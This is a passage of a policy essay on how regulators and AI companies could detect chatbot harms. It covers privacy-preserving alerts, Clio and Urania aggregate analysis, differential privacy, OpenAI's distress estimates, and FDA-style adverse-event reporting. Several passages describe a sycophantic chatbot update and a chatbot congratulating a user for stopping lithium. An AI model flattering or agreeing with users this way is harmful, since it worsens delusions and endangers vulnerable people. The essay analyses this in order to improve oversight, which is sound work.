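Neither company's announcement gives a regulator access to the alerts or the text. A regulator with legal powers could demand the conversation from the customer, but it would first have to know which customer to ask, and private companies hold the alerts that would identify the customer. GovAI's proposed duty to preserve data would fall on the developers of advanced models, who no longer have the text under this arrangement, so a law would have to cover their customers too.

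Courts may face the same question. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said zero-data-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs on a customer's servers.

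Customer storage has one advantage for investigators. A hospital that uses a chatbot with patients could keep its conversations for a year, under the rules that already govern its medical records, without the model company keeping them that long. A year would be long enough to investigate many slow harms. But the hospital would have to choose to keep them, and CBINEWS reports Gogia's view that zero retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it.

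### Proving what the software does

Under this approach, customers have to trust that the software sends out only an alert. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues for technical guarantees that people can audit, rather than policy alone. The two main tools for this are confidential computing and remote attestation. Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds this kind of infrastructure.

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor, where even the owner of the machine can't read the memory. Remote attestation proves which program is running there. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The customer compares this hash with the hash of a version it has inspected, and releases the decryption key for its conversations only if they match. If the inspected program can output only a category and a severity, an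 employee can't use it to copy out the text, and a modified version wouldn't receive the decryption key.

This is a good answer to customers who don't trust the provider's staff. It would not show that the alerts are accurate, because a bad classifier runs just as well on secure hardware. Tetali lists updates among the challenges, along with appeals, incidents and whom people must still trust. Every change to the classifier changes the hash, so customers would have to either inspect each new version, which delays protection against new attacks, or approve versions automatically, which makes the proof much less useful.

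Attestation might be more useful to a regulator than either company has suggested. If two providers ran the same approved classifier, the regulator could use attestation to check that their alert counts came from it, which would make the counts easier to compare. The regulator would still need a way to find out how often the classifier was wrong.

### People who use consumer chatbots

Both designs are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, to which ZDR never applied. Even in an app built on the API, the customer these designs protect is the company that owns the app. When someone confides in a companion chatbot, the company that owns it still holds the whole conversation, and may have a much smaller security team than OpenAI's.

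With ChatGPT or Claude, no business sits between the user and the provider to hold the text. The nearest equivalent would be to leave conversations on the user's own phone and send the provider an alert. That would protect privacy well but leave the investigation to the user, and a user who is convinced they have discovered new physics is unlikely to investigate.

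## The case for keeping only aggregate summaries

A company that runs a consumer chatbot has to process users' conversations, but nobody there necessarily has to read or keep them. In the invented case, the reason to withdraw the update is the rise in serious delusions from 10 users in a million to 30. The company can act on that rise without knowing who those users are. On this view, oversight is mostly about populations: how common a harm is, whether it is rising, and which version of the model it came with.

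Reading conversations one at a time is also slow and unpleasant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review, and a worker who felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024) to replace most of this reading with statistics. Most later systems build on it or were designed in response to it.

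Suppose somebody asks Claude to help them complain to their landlord in Leeds about mould. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and extracts attributes called "facets", such as the language, the number of turns and a short summary of the request. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other proper nouns, so the summary might be "The user asked for help writing a complaint to a landlord".

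Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. For each group, a stronger model reads 50 of the summaries, along with 50 similar ones from outside the group, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Clio also combines the groups into larger ones, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

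Two more steps protect privacy. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of groups it uses, because a spammer could use it to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed. The whole process costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

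### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, and this figure matters more for oversight. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

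The test gave Clio the list of topics in advance, so it measured only how well Clio sorted conversations into them. When Clio generated its own topics, the team judged the results sensible but did not score them. People checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% of them accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out topics from long conversations that covered several.

These results are good for describing what people commonly do with a chatbot, but less reassuring for a harm that affects 300 conversations in a million, because about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there.

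To test privacy, a model rated material from 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which Anthropic counts as private. After the summary step this fell to about 1.5%, and none of the final group descriptions scored below 4. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But Claude models both remove the private details and check for them, so they could miss the same detail at both steps, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from summaries of this kind.

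### What Anthropic used it for

Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed accounts that were all using the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

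Anthropic also ran Clio when it didn't know what to expect, such as after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic acted against was ordinary campaigning that its policy forbids, such as writing campaign material.

Perhaps the most useful application was checking Anthropic's own safety classifiers. A model scored 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each group of similar conversations, the team compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to mistakes by the classifiers. They wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with security questions, and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They missed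 translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of one group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The concern score also comes from a model, though it matched human ratings fairly well on 200 conversations.

A company could use the same comparison to find out which kinds of alert are unreliable without anyone reading the flagged text.

However, these safety results required more than aggregates. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the privacy check on descriptions. It can also trace results to individual accounts, and a few authorised staff can read flagged conversations. The spam network formed a large group, so it might have shown up in the ordinary version too, but a title and a count would not have been enough for Anthropic to confirm that the accounts were coordinated or to remove them. Aggregates alone are better suited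 to a problem like the over-agreeable update, where the remedy is to change the model rather than ban users.

### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a version built at Google with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The guarantee is that a published result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing:

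Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the program that produces the result, and it must use some randomness. D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible results. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, often zero.

If epsilon is 1 and delta is 0, no result can be more than e times (about 2.7 times) as likely with a person's record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the person was in the data could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

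The program can make a simple count differentially private by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and usually produces small values. Suppose a company publishes the number of users who showed signs of a delusion each week, and each person adds at most one case. With an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

A true count of 100 already varies by chance by about 10 from week to week, so the noise makes almost no difference. A count of 3 varies by about 1.7, and the noise is nearly as large as that. A minimum group size of 10 would be worse still for a count that small, because the company would publish nothing and a reader couldn't tell whether there had been 3 cases, 9 or none.

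The guarantee also weakens with each publication. Someone who is counted every week for a year contributes to 52 results, and the results' epsilons add up. To keep the total for the year at 1, the company would have to use 52 times as much noise each week.

| Standard deviation of the weekly count | 100 cases | 3 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 10 | 1.7 |
| Chance and noise, epsilon of 1 each week | 10.1 | 2.2 |
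| Chance and noise, epsilon of 1 for the whole year | 74 | 74 |

With the annual limit, the noise would hide even 100 cases a week. Publishing monthly would help, since each count would include more cases and there would be fewer counts. Breaking the figures down makes cases harder to detect. If the invented chatbot's 300 monthly victims were spread evenly over 100 countries, each country would have 3, and a minimum count of 10 would hide them all.

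### Systems since Clio

Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips the group if the noisy size is too small. It describes each remaining group using only common keywords from a fixed list of about 200, so a description can't repeat something that only one person wrote.

Urania's privacy protection makes the descriptions vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, a simplified copy of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues found that 72% of the topics identified without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's output at the loosest settings, but only 8% did at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. An AI judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, though the researchers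 suspect that people would notice the lost detail.

By 2026 Google was using Urania on real users' data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...* (2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images without looking at any images or individual prompts. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, which is very strict. They left out any group of fewer than 50 conversations, which is fine for studying popular uses but would be a serious problem when searching for rare harms.

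Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weakest for heavy users, the people oversight most needs to count. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* averaged about 250 conversations each. An epsilon of 0.04 for one conversation could grow to 10 for 250, which allows a result to be 22,000 times as likely with the person's conversations as without them. Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

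In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared several private systems by having an AI agent answer questions using only each system's published output. On one artificial dataset, with an epsilon of 1, 65% of the statements the agent drew from Urania's output were correct, but they covered only 18% of what it should have found. The researchers' own system, SHIP, starts from the questions analysts want answered and releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data. Privacy thresholds tend to remove rare categories, so a model uses general knowledge to suggest which ones are likely missing. On real chats, SHIP's output covered 84% to 89% of the expected findings, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the correct answers may favour it.

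SHIP would suit a regulator that already knows which questions to ask, while Clio is better for open-ended exploration. SHIP also did badly with conversations that moved through several topics. Its table showed too many short paths and missed the long ones. A delusion may develop along a long path, from a physics question to a private theory to the belief that the user has made a discovery and must tell the world.

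### Summaries still need conversations

All of these systems need the text of users' conversations. Clio processes raw conversations in a restricted environment, and Anthropic excludes trusted zero-retention customers from it. Differential privacy, as Urania applies it, protects only the published output and does not limit what the company holds while producing it.

How long a company must keep the text of conversations depends on the design. Two of the samples in the Clio paper covered 8 days and 21 days, which would fit within a 30-day retention period, but Google's image study covered 90 days. A company could summarise each conversation as it ends and delete the text immediately. However, it would hold a sentence or two about every conversation until it had enough to group, and it couldn't go back to the text to answer a new question. Chen and colleagues mention another Google system that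 produces its summaries inside protected hardware, like the confidential computing described earlier, and adds noise to the totals.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known population figures on possible harm to users are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They are simpler than Clio's output because OpenAI decided in advance what to count. It wrote detailed guides to how certain kinds of distress appear in conversation, had outside experts review the definitions, and estimated how often each kind occurred in real use.

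Platformer converted the first percentage into people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The same calculation gives the other two totals.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

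Some people appear in more than one row, so the totals can't be added together. The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs, while the percentage for messages also includes implicit ones.

With numbers this large, the noise from differential privacy would hardly matter. Classification errors matter far more. OpenAI acknowledges that its system raises some false alarms but doesn't give the error rate. If it wrongly flagged 0.02% of users for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 160,000 of the 560,000.

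OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially, and said that later measurements might not be comparable. The figures still seem to be current, since the paper *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026) cites the 0.15% for suicidal planning. OpenAI now publishes aggregate data on how people use ChatGPT over time, as in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). It could add rates of distress to the same series, and a regulator would learn more from a rate it could follow than from a single estimate.

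### What a regulator can learn from a rate

A regulator can learn from the 0.07% figure that the problem is rare for any one user but large in total, and decide that it deserves attention. It could ask for the same figure by age group, country and model version, and compare the rate before and after an update. Aggregates can also help outsiders design better tests. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to the companies' chatbots about mental health, and used it to make its simulated users more realistic. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with role-play and creative writing about suicide.

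The rate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused any of these cases. It also doesn't show whether the 560,000 are the same people each week, so the total over a year could be anywhere from 560,000 to 29 million people.

It also leaves out what the chatbot said. OpenAI reported separately that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but didn't give the rate in real use before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer.

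Comparing companies is even harder because they measure different things. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people wanted things like emotional support or companionship. Most of those conversations are presumably harmless, while OpenAI's headline figures are shares of users who show signs of a problem. A regulator would have to require companies to use the same definition and unit, and then find a way to check each company's classifier.

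Answering some questions requires information about individuals. For example, separate totals for depression and for sycophancy cannot show whether ChatGPT is more sycophantic towards people with more symptoms of depression. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links people's chats to their scores on a depression questionnaire. Participants with higher scores had more conversations about mental health (5.7% of the total, against 3.1%), but ChatGPT was generally no more sycophantic towards them.

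In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 45% of the reports described a suspected first episode of mental illness, and 11% described an existing illness getting worse. A regulator might respond differently to a product that makes healthy people ill than to one that worsens existing illness, but a weekly count could combine both kinds of case.

A rate can also miss a failed safeguard. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on such a failure. The number of teenagers who show signs of suicidal intent could stay the same whether or not warnings reach their parents, and the families may be the first to know that no warning came.

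## The case for reporting AI harms as drug and device harms are reported

Relatives, doctors and users often know about harms that don't appear in the provider's records. For drugs and medical devices, the FDA has collected reports from such people and from manufacturers for decades. Whoever files a report describes something bad that happened after somebody used a product, but doesn't have to prove that the product caused it.

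Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, trace the drug rules back to Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 people in the 1930s after its maker sold it without any safety tests. In response, Congress required evidence of safety before sale in 1938. In 1962 it also required drug companies to report adverse reactions discovered after sale.

### How a drug report works

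Suppose a woman starts taking a new migraine drug and three weeks later goes into hospital with liver failure. Her doctor suspects the drug but doesn't have to tell anyone, because reporting to FAERS is mandatory only for manufacturers and voluntary for clinicians and patients. Clinicians who do report get some protection from civil lawsuits.

The doctor could file a report directly through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, but phones the company instead. The company now has to decide whether it has a valid report, which needs four elements:

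- a patient
- a reporter
- a suspect drug
- an adverse event

The patient must be a particular person, but the company doesn't need her name. Her age or initials are enough. A remark that "some people have had liver trouble on this" would not count as a report, because nobody could tell whether it referred to two patients or 20.

The threshold for reporting is low so that companies report early. A company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA about an event that is both serious and "unexpected", such as liver failure when the drug's label doesn't mention it. Other events go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly.

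Meanwhile, the company asks the doctor what dose the patient was taking, when she started, whether she was taking anything else, and whether her liver recovered after she stopped taking the drug. A recovery would suggest that the drug harmed her liver, while heavy use of paracetamol would suggest another cause. The company sends the answers to the FDA as an addition to the first report.

Somebody also has to translate each report's wording into a standard term. One doctor might write "liver failure", another "hepatic failure", and a patient "my liver packed up". A computer can count these together only if they carry the same code. According to the FDA, FAERS uses codes from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) and follows an international format for safety reports.

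The woman's husband and a hospital pharmacist might also report the event, so the database could hold three reports of it. Reviewers look for duplicates by matching ages, dates and drugs, but the FDA warns users of its public dashboard that many remain.

FDA staff regularly examine the database, partly by checking whether one harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a drug. If they find a possible risk, the agency puts the drug on a public quarterly list, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. Listing a drug means that FDA is investigating it, not that it has found a causal link. The agency may later decide that there is no link, change the label, ask for more data or have the drug withdrawn. The public can also search the reports themselves, without the details that would identify a patient.

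### How a device report differs

Device manufacturers must report some near misses. According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, they must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. For example, if an infusion pump stops overnight on a hospital ward and a nurse replaces it before the patient is harmed, the manufacturer may still have to report the malfunction.

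The hospital doesn't have to report this malfunction, though it may. It will probably complain to the manufacturer, which must keep complaints on file and assess whether each one is reportable. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the deadlines in the table.

| | Drug report | Device report |
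|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals |
| Who may file | Clinicians, patients and the public | Clinicians, patients and the public |
| What companies must report | Adverse events | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions |
| Company's deadline | 15 calendar days if serious and unexpected | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action |
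| Codes | Medical terms for the event | Separate codes for the device's fault and the patient's injury |
| Product details | Mainly the drug and the dose | Also the model, the lot or serial number, and the device identifier |

The last row matters more for devices than for drugs. One tablet of a drug is much like another, but two pumps of the same brand may have different parts or software. A unique device identifier can include the lot, the serial number or, for software, the version, which helps an investigator tell a bad batch from a bad design. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the identifier and the model number among MAUDE's searchable fields. The manufacturer can also get the pump back, test it and send the FDA a supplemental report.

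The pump's fault has a code, "Pumping Stopped". openFDA, the agency's open data service, counts 28,872 uses of it in reports received between late April and late August 2026. Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA’s eMDR System* reports that the device codes come from a forum of regulators in several countries. The same fault can therefore have the same code abroad.

Codes work less well for faults that nobody has seen before. In the same four months, reporters used "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" 15,295 times, more often than "Computer Software Problem" (11,850). Somebody has to read the written description in each of those reports to find out what went wrong.

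The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and says it reviews them all. It acknowledges that the reports can't show how common an event is, because many events go unreported and the agency doesn't know how often people use each device. Companies can also fail to report harms properly. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports on a study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 events.

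### The move to AEMS

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) and began moving its separate databases into it. FAERS and the databases for vaccines and for animal drugs and foods moved immediately. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. That is only about $6 a report, though this figure presumably excludes most of the cost of the experts who read the reports.

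Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that companies' reporting duties stayed the same under AEMS. The main change for the public is that AEMS publishes reports in near real time, while FAERS published them quarterly. That gives reviewers less time to weed out bad reports before publication. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* said it was unclear how the FDA would check the reports' credibility.

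MAUDE was due to move by the end of May, but the evidence that it did is mixed. Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, told device makers in June that the data had moved, though the old search page might stay up for a while. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 18 August, still drew on MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. FDA's *CDRH New*, the device centre's list of announcements, mentions no completed move between early August and 25 November. So MAUDE apparently kept running for months after the deadline, whether or not AEMS also had a copy of its data.

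### What a report could add for AI

A report starts from a person who has been harmed, such as someone who is in hospital or has lost their savings, whereas an alert starts from text that a classifier has flagged as a possible problem. A psychiatrist who sees three patients in a month with delusions about a new physics can report the cases even if no classifier has a category for such delusions.

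*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues that with adverse-event reporting, regulators don't have to list every possible harm in advance, because they can define a reportable event by its result, such as material harm to somebody's life, property or finances. The report lists this benefit first.

A voluntary report also contains only what the reporter decides to share. A sister could write, "My brother, who is 34, stopped taking his lithium after a chatbot congratulated him on deciding to, and he went into hospital on 3 May." Once she adds the chatbot's name and her own, the report has all four elements of a valid drug report and includes none of the conversation. If investigators later need the conversation, they can ask her brother for it, as a drug company asks for test results. He might have preferred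 her to say nothing, but her report reveals much less than his chat history would.

Reports also work where the model's developer has no text of the conversation, as with a business customer on zero data retention. The extreme case is an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. No company sees those conversations, so none can store, scan or summarise them, but a doctor can still report what happened to a patient.

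Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) draws a lesson from social media. Platforms didn't have to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers knew little about those harms until there was a mental health crisis.

### How the proposals would work

In 2025 Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems. Most of their design for AI resembles the reporting rules that drug companies already follow. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users and the businesses that build on the models could report anything else. Developers that reported promptly and openly would get some protection from punishment, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Reports about AI in medical devices would go to the FDA and those about AI in aircraft to the aviation system, so the government could rely partly on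 existing systems.

They also want outside researchers to have access to anonymised data. They cite RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that found adverse reactions to cancer treatments and blood thinners which trials and ordinary reports had missed.

Like Bommasani and colleagues, they would start with a narrow definition of a reportable event and widen it later, because a broad one could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. If OpenAI had to report each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would file more reports in just over five weeks than the FDA receives for all products in a year. In many of those cases, the chatbot may have done nothing wrong.

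A narrow definition can conflict with the aim of discovering harms that nobody expected, depending on what makes it narrow. Gailmard and colleagues suggest starting with events such as safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches. A chatbot enthusiastically agreeing with somebody's theory of physics doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. A rule covering deaths and hospital admissions, whatever the model had done, would be just as narrow but would include the worst cases of delusion. The California report's definition, which is based on results, is closer to this.

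In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could be exempted from mandatory reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This seems to work against the report's own argument, because the developers that had tested most thoroughly for expected harms would no longer have to report unexpected ones.

Drawing on nine industries, Wei and Heim set out seven choices that any designer of a reporting system has to make, rather than proposing a single system. The table applies their list to FDA device reports and to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which many people regard as the best voluntary system.

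| Choice | FDA device reports | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find unsafe products and act on them | Learn from mistakes |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, hospitals and the public, to the regulator | Mainly aviation staff, to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety |
| How far the harm has gone | Injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Mostly hazards and near misses |
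| Enforcement | Mandatory for companies and hospitals | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Public reports don't identify patients | NASA removes identities before sharing reports |
| What follows | Review, and sometimes a recall | Warnings and lessons for the industry |

The first choice affects most of the others. A pilot will admit a mistake if the report goes to NASA and the aviation regulator mostly can't use it to punish anyone, but would probably keep quiet if the report might lead to a fine. Wei and Heim conclude that a government wanting both candour and accountability may need two separate systems.

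The aviation system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, but it has been hard to copy. NASA also runs a version for American railways, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that a similar system for AI would do better, because AI companies compete fiercely and already share little about their models. The compulsory part of the FDA's model therefore looks more likely to work for AI developers than voluntary reporting like aviation's.

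Reports of harm also have to reach the government. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. People hurt by an AI product will probably complain to the company whose name is on the app, so an official website for public reports would miss most of them. Drug and device companies have to pass on the serious complaints they receive, and AI companies would need the same duty. It would have to cover the small firm that built a companion app as well as the developer of the model.

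The cost is uncertain too. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to cost less than most other regulation, since companies pay only when something goes wrong and the agency mostly waits for reports. But investigating reports costs more than storing them, and Bommasani and colleagues also cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over 10 years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks.

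### A product that keeps changing

A migraine tablet bought today contains the same compound as one bought 10 years ago, so reports about it can build up for years. A company may replace an AI model after only a few months. At 15 reports a month, the over-agreeable chatbot would lead to only about 30 reports if the company replaced it after two months, and many of those could arrive after the replacement.

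Medical devices are a better comparison than drugs because their software also changes, and a report can include the version. A chatbot's user may not know which version they were talking to, but the provider can look it up from the account and the date if it keeps that metadata. Automated driving is an even closer comparison. Gailmard and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars have had to send accident data to the US road safety agency within a day. But a delusion is much harder to notice than a crash, so fast reporting by developers wouldn't remove the long delay before somebody complains. Late reports would still be useful if the next version had the same fault.

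Investigators would also need access to the AI model involved, just as device investigators need the pump back. They could test an old model for the reported behaviour only if the company had kept a working copy. Keeping old models would intrude much less on users' privacy than keeping old conversations.

The drug system also relies on labels. A company knows that liver failure is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. No chatbot comes with an agreed list of known side effects, so under a 15-day rule for "unexpected" harms, companies would argue about what they had expected. A regulator could require each developer to publish such a list, or it could ask for urgent reports of all the most serious outcomes, whether expected or not.

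### No doctor in between

A doctor who prescribes a drug knows the patient is taking it and watches for side effects. Chatbots need no prescription, so a patient's medical notes are unlikely to mention one. A psychiatrist might treat a delusion for weeks before learning that the patient had been discussing it with a chatbot every night.

Pesticide reporting suggests that a system for reporting harms can work without a prescriber. Pesticides can harm farm workers, or people far away who eat the crop. According to Wei and Heim, American authorities gather reports from workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals, and pass them between local, state and national agencies. Reports of AI harms could come from a similar mix of sources, perhaps including crisis helplines and schools. Wei and Heim also cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reported most of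 the new incidents, but patients and their families reported some that nobody else had.

Doctors would still see many of the worst cases, because people with psychosis or serious injuries often end up in hospital. Doctors would have to start asking patients about chatbot use, as they already ask about alcohol and medicines. This is a small change for each doctor, but it could take years to become routine.

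### Users who don't know they have been harmed

Someone who develops a rash can see it, even if they don't know which drug caused it, but someone with a delusion may think that the chatbot is the only one who understands them, and is more likely to recommend the chatbot than to report it. Gailmard and colleagues accept that reports are useful only if the people filing them can recognise a reportable event. They suggest clear criteria, a simple form, and heavier duties for organisations with more expertise or better access to the model's output.

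Reporting helps when someone other than the user can see the harm. For example, a relative may notice that the user has stopped sleeping, or a doctor may admit the user to hospital. It does little for harms that nobody around the person harmed can see. A tenant whom an AI screening tool wrongly rejected may never learn that the landlord used one, and a person who followed bad pension advice may not find out for 20 years. Reports will rarely reveal such cases, and finding them would require testing the system or analysing statistics on its decisions.

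Companies have a similar problem, because their deadline starts when they become aware of an event. The FDA defines a complaint about a device as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in it. A pump's owner has to contact the manufacturer to complain, but a chatbot's user can tell the chatbot, "Your advice put me in hospital." That message would arguably be a complaint under the device definition. To comply, the provider would have to search everybody's conversations for complaints, which would bring back the monitoring that reports were supposed to make unnecessary. An AI rule could instead count only what people send through a reporting form or to customer support. It would miss some of the angriest messages, but users would still choose whether to report.

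## How many harms go unreported, and what reporting laws change

Researchers have studied the reporting of drug side effects for decades, and they usually find that most side effects are never reported and so are missing from databases of harm reports. Medical device manufacturers are legally required to report harms, but many of their reports arrive late or in the wrong category, and for almost 20 years the FDA let some of them go into a file that doctors couldn't see. The new American AI laws require far fewer reports than the device rules do.

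### How much is missing for drugs

Researchers measure underreporting of drug side effects by searching for cases intensively, for example by checking every patient on a ward, and then counting how many reached the official reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the side effects never reached the system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

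If 82% of cases go unreported, each report represents five or six cases, but if 98% do, it represents 50. A regulator with 18 reports could therefore be looking at anywhere from 100 to 900 cases. In the invented example from the first section, 300 delusions a month would lead to about 18 reports at the median rate of underreporting.

Serious side effects are reported somewhat more often than side effects overall, but not everywhere. In five of the general practice studies, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, 95% of even the serious ones went unreported. In another 19 studies of particular drugs and the serious reactions they cause, the median was 85%.

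Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is one of the hardest side effects to overlook. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases over six years, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. Among 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian hospital, staff reported 71.6% of cases. Whether a reaction is reported may therefore depend as much on the habits of staff as on how ill the patient is.

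Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, compared the number of side effect cases in FAERS with the number expected. They calculated the expected number from estimates of how much people used each drug, using side effects whose frequency was already known from drug labels and published papers. For statins, which lower cholesterol, FAERS had between 0.01% and 44% of the expected cases, depending on the side effect. For biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, the range was 0.002% to more than 100%.

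A figure above 100% means that FAERS held more reports than the expected number of cases. Duplicate reports could explain that, or the expected number may have been too low. Multiplying every count in FAERS by 17 would not correct it, because one side effect may need a multiplier of two and another 10,000.

*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, still describes the extent of underreporting as unknown. It relies on a 2006 estimate that people report 5% to 10% of side effects.

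### Why people don't report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why doctors, pharmacists and nurses don't file reports. Knowledge and attitudes mattered much more than age, sex and experience, which made little difference.

| Reason | Studies that found it, out of 65 |
|---|---|
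| Not knowing what to report, or how | 56 |
| Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 55 |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe and well understood | 30 |
| Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 29 |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was to blame | 22 |
| No form to hand | 22 |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 |
| Belief that reporting is somebody else's job | 12 |
| Worry about the patient's confidentiality | 6 |

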